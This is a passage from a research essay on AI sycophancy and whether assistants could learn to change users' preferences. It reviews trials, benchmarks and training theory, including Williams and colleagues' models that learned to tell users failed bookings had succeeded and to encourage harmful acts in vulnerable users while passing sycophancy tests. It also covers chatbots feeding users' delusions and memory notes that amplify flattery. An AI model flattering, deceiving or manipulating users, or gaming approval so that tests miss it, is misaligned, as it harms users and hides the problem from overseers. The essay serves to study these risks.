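The clearest evidence that liking and wanting can separate comes from a trial of friendliness rather than flattery. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five settings, and to either personal topics or British politics. (They also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which had little effect on most outcomes.)

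Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) distinguish relationship-seeking from sycophancy in *CoMPASS*, a benchmark for how readily models encourage attachment. They point out that a model can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or try to form a bond without being sycophantic. In the steered model, though, the two rose together. When Kirk and colleagues tested it across a slightly wider range of settings than they used in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Flattery may therefore have contributed to the trial's results, but the trial can't separate its effect from the effects of jokes, expressed feelings and the model's other relationship-seeking behaviors.

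After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People tiring of warmth would explain only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points.

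Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. Every week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and rose faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. But this measure of wanting is a single question, and sadness that the conversations had ended could be a passing mood.

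Before and after the four weeks, participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in the future. After adjusting for their earlier answers, those who used warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who used cold ones. Liking one particular assistant explains this result less fully, because the question was about AI companionship in general. In a parallel trial with 1,506 people who had only one session, the warm versions made no detectable difference to such intentions a month later. Repeated contact therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

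People's predictions of their own behaviour may be unreliable, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session. But on average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so the evidence for attachment to the warm versions is weaker than the survey answers alone would suggest.

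The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting had each risen or fallen. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, a pattern the researchers describe as showing signals of dependency. There were only four groups, so some people would have landed in this one by chance. The difference between warm and cold versions is a better measure, and it was about one additional person in this group for every 23 who used a warm version. Four weeks with a warm version produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health, so the stronger attachment did not seem to reflect any improvement in people's lives.

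### Choosing AI over other people

If an assistant changes what people want, the change should show in how often they choose it over other people. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

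Most of this gap came from the conversations with humans. Among people assigned to the AI, about 68% had already wanted it, and that share barely rose. Among those assigned to a stranger, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected.

After talking to AI, participants also thought it offered more emotional support than they had expected. Those who had originally asked for a human now rated its support as highly as those who had asked for AI did before their conversations. People can therefore choose differently next time because they have found a new source of support, even if what they want hasn't changed.

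Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is the closest these studies come to showing a preference change in ordinary use. Participants were choosing between kinds of company rather than between products, and the question did not limit "human" to strangers. But the researchers did not vary how sycophantic ChatGPT was, so the trial can't show that flattery caused the shift. Participants may also have learned that ChatGPT was better at personal conversations than they had thought.

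None of these longer trials followed people after the conversations ended. They show that attitudes can change within a month, but not whether the change would last a month without the assistant or keep growing over a year.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes a two-week follow-up, though with only 53 participants. They rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to shift their judgements. Some judgements became stricter and others more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants' judgements of four other scenarios, which they discussed with a control chatbot, did not change. A judgement that something is wrong is closer to a person's values than an opinion about an assistant, so this is some evidence that a chatbot can change values. But this chatbot pushed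 people towards new judgements, whereas a flattering one mostly endorses the judgements they already have.

### How flattery can produce delusions

Agreeing with what people already think can still change their beliefs a great deal. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots made people very confident in outlandish beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the conversations it studied, chatbots attributed grand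 significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

Chandra and colleagues show that even a perfect reasoner could end up in the same position. In their model, a user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of the two, with a probability that matches how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents evidence for the claim the user has just voiced.

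Each piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim it supports is true. One piece therefore raises a trusting user's confidence from 50% to 60%, which makes them more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round and hear more support for it. Once they have heard twelve more pieces for one side than for the other, they are over 99% sure. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds.

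The user weighs each piece of evidence correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot selects it fairly. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence made these spirals rarer, but they still happened because it could choose which truths to mention. Warning the user also helped, but a warned user has to work out from the same conversation how sycophantic the chatbot is. Moderate sycophancy was hard enough to detect that some warned users still spiralled.

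The chatbot in this model validates one statement at a time without aiming to convince the user of anything, and the false certainty is a by-product. The model also represents only beliefs, not wants. Real cases may involve more than changes in belief, and Chandra and colleagues mention people who spend excessive time with a chatbot and withdraw from others. Still, a man who believes his universe is false may leave his family because of that belief, even if he cares about them as much as before.

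### Easier to please, or only more attached

Whether people change in ways that make them easier to serve matters for Russell's argument. If users grew fonder of flattery, they should rate the same flattery higher in the third week than in the first. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, most ratings after each conversation, including mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. Only users' feeling that the AI understood them rose, and it rose faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite on a similar measure, with feelings of connection and understanding falling by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions.

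More flattery or warmth doesn't necessarily bring more approval. Kirk and colleagues found that engagement and attachment were highest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions of ChatGPT, reports that many found flattery irritating, and that one wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly". People who post complaints may be unusually annoyed, but their reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that flattery steadily makes users easier to flatter.

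The evidence for attachment is stronger. After weeks of conversations, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship or to take personal matters to an AI, even when they enjoyed the conversations less. Such users are harder to please but more likely to return, so whether they are easier to serve depends on whether success is measured by ratings or by repeat visits. If they also find their friends less satisfying, the assistant has less competition for their time.

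Russell himself emphasized predictability, which none of these studies reports. A trial could test it by training one model on participants' messages and ratings from the first week and another on those from the last week, then comparing how well each predicts other messages and ratings from the same week. If sycophancy makes people more predictable, accuracy should improve more between the first week and the last in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. Attachment alone might make it easier to predict whether someone will come back the next day, but not what they will ask.

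The simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests one way flattery could make people more predictable. An undecided user voices either opinion with equal probability, while a user who is 99% sure almost always voices the same one. But a chatbot that can invent evidence can validate either opinion, so it doesn't need the user to settle on one. A recommender has to predict what people will click on before they see it, so it benefits when their choices become easier to predict. An assistant can often read the user's opinion in the message it is answering, so it has less to gain from making that opinion predictable.

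## Memory and long conversations compared with a longer training horizon

Russell's argument depends on a long training horizon, which means that training credits an answer with rewards that arrive much later. Memory and long conversations extend a user's relationship with an assistant, but they don't necessarily lengthen the training horizon. In a long conversation, the model has many earlier messages in front of it when it answers. Memory keeps information between conversations, so the assistant may know a user's opinions before they type anything.

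Memory, long conversations and a longer training horizon can each occur without the other two. Someone who argues with an assistant for 25 turns in one evening has a long conversation, even if the system deletes everything afterwards and was trained only on scores for single replies. A saved note that the user likes short answers is memory, and it can affect a conversation of one message. A company could also train an assistant that has no memory, rewarding it when people come back the following week. That assistant would not recognize anyone, but training could still favour habits that bring people back, such as ending each conversation on an unfinished story.

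### The same model with memory off and on

Suppose a company freezes a model's weights after training, and a user asks the model whether a twenty-minute wedding speech is good. The model's input contains the speech, the question and, if memory is on, a note from an earlier conversation recording that the user is proud of their writing and was hurt when a friend criticized it. Suppose the model praises the speech 40% of the time without the note and 60% of the time with it.

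The objective is the same in both cases, because training ended before the note existed. Memory adds some text *m* to the input, so the probability of answer *y* to message *x* changes from π(*y* | *x*) to π(*y* | *x*, *m*), but the policy π stays the same. Training made the model tend to favour answers that people approve of, and the note adds information about what this person would approve of. If the extra praise makes the user fonder of praise by July, the model receives no reward for that change.

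Memory systems fit this description. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual steps, none of which involves a reward. The system extracts facts and preferences from past conversations and stores them. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the stored items that resemble the request and adds them to the text the model reads before answering.

A few lines of text can greatly change a trained model's behaviour. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of the conversations and GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%. Instructions to put accuracy first cut these rates to 7.4% and 3.1%, but several models also became colder and ignored feelings the user had mentioned. If instructions can remove most of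 a model's sycophancy without retraining, a note about the user could plausibly increase it.

### What a profile does to agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues came close to running the thought experiment with real people in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for their usual AI questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the person had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile based on that history. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

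| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, the profile raised agreement far more than the full history did, although the profile was drawn entirely from that history. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They also found that models did not agree significantly more with students whose personalities the models had inferred more accurately. So the rise in agreement probably didn't come from the models inferring what each student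 liked to hear.

The result was different for political explanations. When a model explained a policy to a student, its answer moved closer to the student's views only if the model could infer those views from the history. Knowing about the user does seem to matter in this case, though the effect was at most about half a point on a four-point scale.

The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may build and use profiles differently.

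Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular persona. When a one-paragraph profile of that persona came directly before the message, such agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the rise.

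Past conversation had a smaller effect than the profile. About 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of earlier conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation came from a different persona than the current user. Perhaps chatting about someone's life makes a model more agreeable towards whoever speaks next. The profile's effect also fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions separated the profile from the message.

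Length alone doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on how agreeable models are. Jain and colleagues gave models long synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student, and agreement rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports Jain's view that length may sometimes matter more than content. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues added 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding questions, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points. The two studies used different models and measures, and the filler in the first included writing tasks as well as factual questions.

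Personalization may also affect a model's warmth and judgement differently. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, 2026). Personalized models matched users' feelings more closely, but whether their judgements also became less independent depended on the model's role.

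### When a note records a mistake

The benchmark *MemSyco-Bench* includes a simple test that asks factual questions, such as whether the Great Wall can be seen from space, in two versions. One contains only the question, and the other first adds a memory in which the user recalls learning the wrong answer at school. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave that wrong answer 52.3% of the time with the memory and 24.3% without it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for similar failures when the stored notes contain a strong belief, a flattering self-image or a claim to expertise. In these tests, the user applies no pressure and may not even mention the belief in the new conversation.

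This may be sycophancy or gullibility. A model may repeat the mistake because the user would like to hear it or because it takes the note as evidence, and its answers would be the same either way.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial memory systems with showing the model the whole earlier conversation. In each conversation, a simulated user had expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that would justify an immoral act. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's answer on questions it got right without any context. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time with notes from the memory system Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2, for example, went from 4.9% to 7.8%.

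So models that saw less of the past agreed more. Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's reply. When they replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides, the rate for GPT-5.2 on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, with no loss in factual recall. But when the user had been right and GPT-5.2 would otherwise have been wrong, notes from two of the systems led it to the right moral answer about 87% of the time. A model that follows its notes this readily will agree with both good and bad beliefs, even if it has no plan to please anyone.

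### Long conversations under pressure

Several benchmarks test whether models give in as a conversation goes on. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which challenged 17 models over five turns and recorded the turn at which each first abandoned the position it should have held. The results depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o held its position for an average of 4.67 turns when the researchers assigned it a side in a debate, but only 1.23 when the user's question contained an unstated stereotype.

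Its successor, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), goes up to 25 turns. A language model plays a user who is sure of a false claim, never concedes and finds a new argument each time. The conversation ends if the tested model asserts the claim as true. The table shows how often this had happened after 5, 10 and 25 turns, for 100 questions with a false factual premise.

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
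|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These totals can only go up, because each conversation stops at the first collapse. Even a model that was equally likely to collapse in every block of five turns would have a much higher total by turn 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a steady 25% chance of collapse per block would give a total of 76%, more than the 65% Tang and colleagues observed. The claims that survive the early turns are probably the ones a model is most confident in, which would slow the rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro did seem to weaken as the pressure continued. It collapsed on 51 of the 100 claims in the first five turns, then on 42 of the remaining 49 in the next five.

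Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of models that gave in, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed. This makes it less likely that the arguments had simply persuaded the model. The model had learned to yield in such situations, which training on people's approval might produce within a single episode.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures they recorded came after the model's first reply. This is weaker evidence for an effect of length than it seems, because each conversation had five replies and 80% of failures would come after the first if they were spread evenly. The scenarios also save some of the pressure for later turns.

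All these tests use simulated users, and Tang and colleagues explicitly forbid theirs to change its mind. The tests can show that a model changes during a conversation, but not that it changes the person. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in conversations with humans, a more sycophantic reply from the model predicted a more sycophantic next message from the user (b = 0.057). The coefficient was larger in the other direction, from the user's message to the model's reply (b = 0.151). With simulated users, the model instead became less sycophantic after the user became more so. The human pattern is a small feedback loop within one conversation, but these are correlations between turns, so a shift in topic or mood could produce some of them.

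Singh and colleagues describe a similar process for attachment. A user says something slightly affectionate, the assistant accepts it, and the user then says something stronger. By the end, the assistant may accept a description of the relationship that it would have rejected in the first message. The user drives this change, and the assistant goes along with it. When simulated users escalated in this way over up to twelve turns, six of eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations.

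### What memory does to the people using it

Two long trials found no sign that memory makes users easier to please. If it did, users should rate an assistant with memory more highly, and increasingly so as it learned about them. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some models, but not others, access to the participant's earlier chats. Access had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI.

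*Tailored to you* (2026) compared a chatbot with memory, a chatbot personalized from a survey and a control. People in all three groups thought the chatbot became more competent from session to session, at the same rate. Memory also had no detectable effect on how appropriate people found the chatbot's answers or whether they regretted what they had shared or decided.

These results are compatible with the benchmarks, because an assistant can agree more often without its users liking it more. Similarly, extra flattery did not raise ratings in the experiment by Naveed and Fain. The memory in these trials may also have been less intrusive than a profile placed directly before a question. But the trials are evidence against the idea that knowing more about people is enough to win more of their approval.

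The assistant doesn't need memory for the user to change, either. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by assistants that could not remember earlier conversations. The users' own memories of the relationship may have been enough to change how they felt.

### How a flattering profile could feed itself

Memory could still make sycophancy grow over time without further training. Suppose the user mentions in the first session that they think they write well, and the assistant replies that they have a rare gift. The extraction step saves a note that the user is a gifted writer. In the second session, the system places that note in front of a new draft. The assistant reads the draft as the work of a gifted writer and praises it, which produces another note.

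In an invented example, an assistant saves a note whenever it overpraises a draft, which it does 30% of the time without such a note and 45% of the time with one. The rate is 30% in the first session, about 35% in the second and 38% in the third, and then approaches 45%. It can't go higher unless further notes add to the effect of the first. If each session's note replaced the one before, so that an honest session erased the record of flattery, the rate would level off at about 35%. Whether the rate keeps rising or levels off therefore depends on ordinary design choices, such as when the system deletes notes.

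Bensal and colleagues measured parts of this loop by varying whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user's view in an earlier conversation. With one memory system, GPT-5.2 later sided with the user on moral questions 43.7% of the time after a supportive conversation and 31.0% after a critical one. With another, the rates were 24.8% and 15.7%. With Mem0, a third system, the rates were almost the same, as one would expect if its notes leave out the assistant's side. When users admitted their mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. So flattery can lead to more sycophancy in a later conversation, but only if the notes preserve it or the user repeats it.

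*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that save notes for later use. Editing the note, or firmly instructing the agent not to save one, brought the failure rate back to the level of agents that kept nothing between sessions. This is good evidence that the notes carry sycophancy into later sessions. But the paper leaves longer periods and evolving notes to future work. Neither study follows real people over many rounds in which the notes from each sycophantic session feed into the next, so nobody knows whether this feedback loop grows, levels off or dies out in practice.

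A trial could test this by giving everyone the same frozen model for two months. One group's assistant would update its profile of the user after each session, while the other group's would keep the profile from the first week. If unearned praise rose only in the first group, the profile updates would be the cause. At the end of the trial and again a month later, participants would choose between honest and flattering feedback from an unfamiliar assistant, to show whether their preferences had changed as well as their profiles.

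Such loops matter more now that people are starting to use personal agents. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and shop through the user's connected accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). An agent that writes someone's emails could record far more about them than a chatbot that answers questions. It could also act on a flattering note, for instance by sending the speech to the whole family without suggesting any cuts.

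### Which parts of Russell's mechanism memory supplies

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender first had to detect which way each user leaned. An assistant with a profile of the user can skip that stage. Memory would also help a far-sighted assistant carry out a plan over several weeks. Suppose training had taught it to make users rely on it by weakening their trust in critical friends. If it had a record of which friend had suggested cuts to the speech, it could bring up the subject again the next time the user mentioned that friend. Without memory, it could use only remarks that work on almost anyone.

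But memory does not give the model a reason to change the user. Russell's system changes people because the change brings it more reward later, and in the thought experiment no later reward reaches the model. The benchmarks support this reading. Their users were simulated by scripts or other language models, so no answer could change what anybody wanted, yet profiles and notes still made models agree more. Strictly speaking, the counterfactual test concerns training, which had already finished in these cases. Still, the results show that memory can increase flattery even when the model gains nothing from changing the user.

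Any lasting effect on the user would then be a side effect, though perhaps a larger one than before. If an assistant remembers being told that a user is a gifted writer, it may tell them so every week instead of once.

Agents that learn from their own notes complicate this separation. Suppose an agent is instructed to record what works and do more of it. It notes that the user thanked it for praising a speech and criticized it for suggesting cuts, so it praises the next one. Its weights haven't changed, but the notes have had an effect similar to training. If "what works" means thanks at the end of a session, the agent's horizon is as short as in ordinary RLHF. If it means that the user came back more often over the following month, the agent could discover that making people depend on it works. The notes would then lengthen its horizon, because the agent would be using them to connect what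 it did in one session with what the user did weeks later.

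## Whether training on long-run feedback would turn flattery into preference change

An agent that learns from its own notes could end up with a longer horizon by accident. A developer could also lengthen the horizon deliberately, by training an assistant on what people say or do weeks after a conversation. This sounds like a cure for flattery, since the user who gave the twenty-minute wedding speech might mark the assistant down after watching the guests yawn. But it would also supply the part of Russell's argument that ordinary RLHF lacks. Flattery would turn into preference change if five things were true:

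1. Training credits an answer with rewards from later sessions with the same person.
2. The assistant can change that person's standards or wants, and the change lasts until those rewards arrive.
3. The change brings in more reward later than it costs in the meantime.
4. The learning process finds a strategy that produces the change.
5. Nothing else in the training rules that strategy out.

A developer can make the first premise true by choosing what to train on. The month-long trials give some support to the second premise, though they are better evidence of attachment than of a growing preference for praise. The third is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as reward and how long the time horizon is.

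### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers disagree about how long a system's training horizon should be. Some recommend myopic training because it removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later reward. Others have found harmful influence even with a one-step horizon, or have suggested that a longer horizon could remove it. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

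A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten sessions to make someone stop showing drafts to a critical friend, an assistant trained on five-session episodes cannot complete that strategy during training. Shortening the horizon removes such slow strategies but leaves faster ones.

A longer episode also makes influence more worthwhile, because there is more time to make up for ratings lost early on. In an invented example, a user normally rates each session 7 out of 10. The assistant spends three sessions disparaging the user's critical friend, which the user dislikes, rating each session 5. After that, the user wants only praise and rates each flattering session 7.5. The assistant loses six points over the first three sessions and gains half a point in each later one, so disparaging the friend raises its total rating only if the episode lasts at least 16 sessions.

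The result also depends on how much training discounts later ratings. Suppose the sessions continue indefinitely, but each rating counts for 90% as much as the one before. The campaign then loses about 5.4 points and gains only 3.6. At 95%, it loses 5.7 and gains 8.6, so a small change to one training setting gives the manipulation a net gain.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case. A person can be in one of two states of mind. They start in the uninfluenced state, θ₀, and enter the influenced state, θ₁, only if the system takes a particular action. They can't go back, and nothing in the model happens by chance. Each step is scored by the person's state at that step, and r̄ is the average reward per step in the very long run:

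r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h→∞) (1/h) × (total reward over h steps, starting from s and θ)

Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s₁ its state just after the influencing action. Let Π₀ be the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max (π₀ in Π₀) r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

Then, once the horizon is long enough, every best policy influences the person.

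The proof works because the loss from reaching the influenced state is fixed, while the advantage of being there grows by more than ε per step on average. However large the loss is, the advantage eventually exceeds it. Even if Bob scored his first exposure to conspiracy content at −1,000, 13 steps would be enough to make influencing him worthwhile.

The theorem describes the best policies, which training may not find. It also assumes that an influenced person gives more reward on average, which is uncertain for flattery. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm assistants became less engaging over time while users grew more attached to them. The assumption might therefore hold when reward is based on return visits but not when it is based on ratings.

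The last effect works in the opposite direction, because training over a longer horizon can account for harms that appear only later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations.

Suppose a trusting user clicks on 40% of ordinary news and 50% of clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait clicks on only 20% of everything shown afterward. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait. Over ten recommendations, starting with clickbait gets an average of 2.3 clicks, while showing only news gets 4. The best plan is to show nine news items and then one piece of clickbait, because the lost trust can't reduce clicks after the last item. A recommender that replanned before every item, always looking at least one item further ahead, would never reach that last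 step and would keep showing news.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues this worked. They warn that a horizon long enough to reveal clickbait's downsides may also be long enough for a system to learn how to make people addicted.

A medium horizon could be worse than a short or long one. In another of their examples, influencing a person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If the appeal of flattery fades similarly, training on a month of feedback might encourage behaviour that training on a day or a year would not.

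### Training on simulated users' approval

The most relevant experiment on the fourth premise is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the approval of users simulated by other language models. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

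They built four environments. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as gambling or violence. In political conversations, they wanted agreement. In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The therapy and political conversations had one turn each, and the booking and advice conversations had two.

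At first, the model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Most of this exploits tastes the simulated users already had. The therapy users wanted encouragement before the model said anything, and the episode ended after its reply. The lies about bookings changed what users believed, but they only had to work until the users gave their ratings.

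The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent, but the model could also learn from less obvious cues. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, it learned to identify them by their favourite colour. When the opening messages gave no clue, it had to identify them through conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

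Paid raters offer fewer opportunities for this, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A user's conversation contains clues about them, and a memory profile could contain many more.

Standard tests barely detected the change. Even when all users were susceptible, training often had no effect on the model's sycophancy scores. When only 2% of users were susceptible, its scores were no different from the original model's. Even a test that sampled this mix of users and caught every harmful reply would show a rise of only about two percentage points.

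These results also bear on the fifth premise. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking environment the assistant stopped lying and started discouraging people from booking. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

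### Advice that earns a later rating

The advice environment comes closest to Russell's mechanism. A user asks, for example, whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. The assistant replies, and a second model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. The simulation then adds to the conversation whether the user did so. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can make them rate the assistant's later replies more highly. The conversation's score is the average of its ratings, so the first reply gets credit for what happens afterwards. The trained assistant left out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and many more users took those actions.

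This meets the first premise on a very small scale, because the assistant changes something and gains from it one turn later. However, it changes the user's action and mood rather than their wants. If the simulated user's wants stayed fixed, they would still enjoy the bingo and give a high rating, so training would select the same advice. If they could not act on the advice, its later reward would disappear. A real person might come to crave gambling, but the assistant can earn its reward in the simulation without that happening.

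Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call what they found feedback "gaming" rather than "tampering" because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change, such as one in values. They acknowledge that the mathematics could describe it as either, and that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead to better ratings.

They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. But the simulated users may also have had no lasting tastes to change, so even a perfect learning method might have had little more to gain from a longer horizon. A stronger test would compare simulated users whose standards shift with what they hear, at a rate measured in real people, with simulated users whose standards stay fixed. If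 the assistant learned to accept low ratings early on only with the first group, that would directly support the fourth premise.

### What companies reward and what they select for

Companion chatbots were an early case of training on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how the company Chai trained a reward model on automatic signals from users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies. The average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Keeping users in a conversation is a longer-term aim than pleasing them with one reply, but the method still chose one reply at a time.

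Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms, including Chai's, that had publicly described training on user feedback. This is a reason for concern but weak evidence that such training was the cause, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable people.

Meta gives a fuller account in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Trained annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and a model trained to predict their choices provided the main reward. Other models predicted how users would react. Meta used two of these predictions to select training examples: whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and whether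 they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta found user signals noisy, and the paper says that how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

These signals cover user behaviour at most ten minutes ahead. But Meta also compared versions in seven-day live tests. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in "breadth" and 19.4% in "depth", the company's two aggregate measures. These tests form an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, so a version could win by making people want more AI company within a week.

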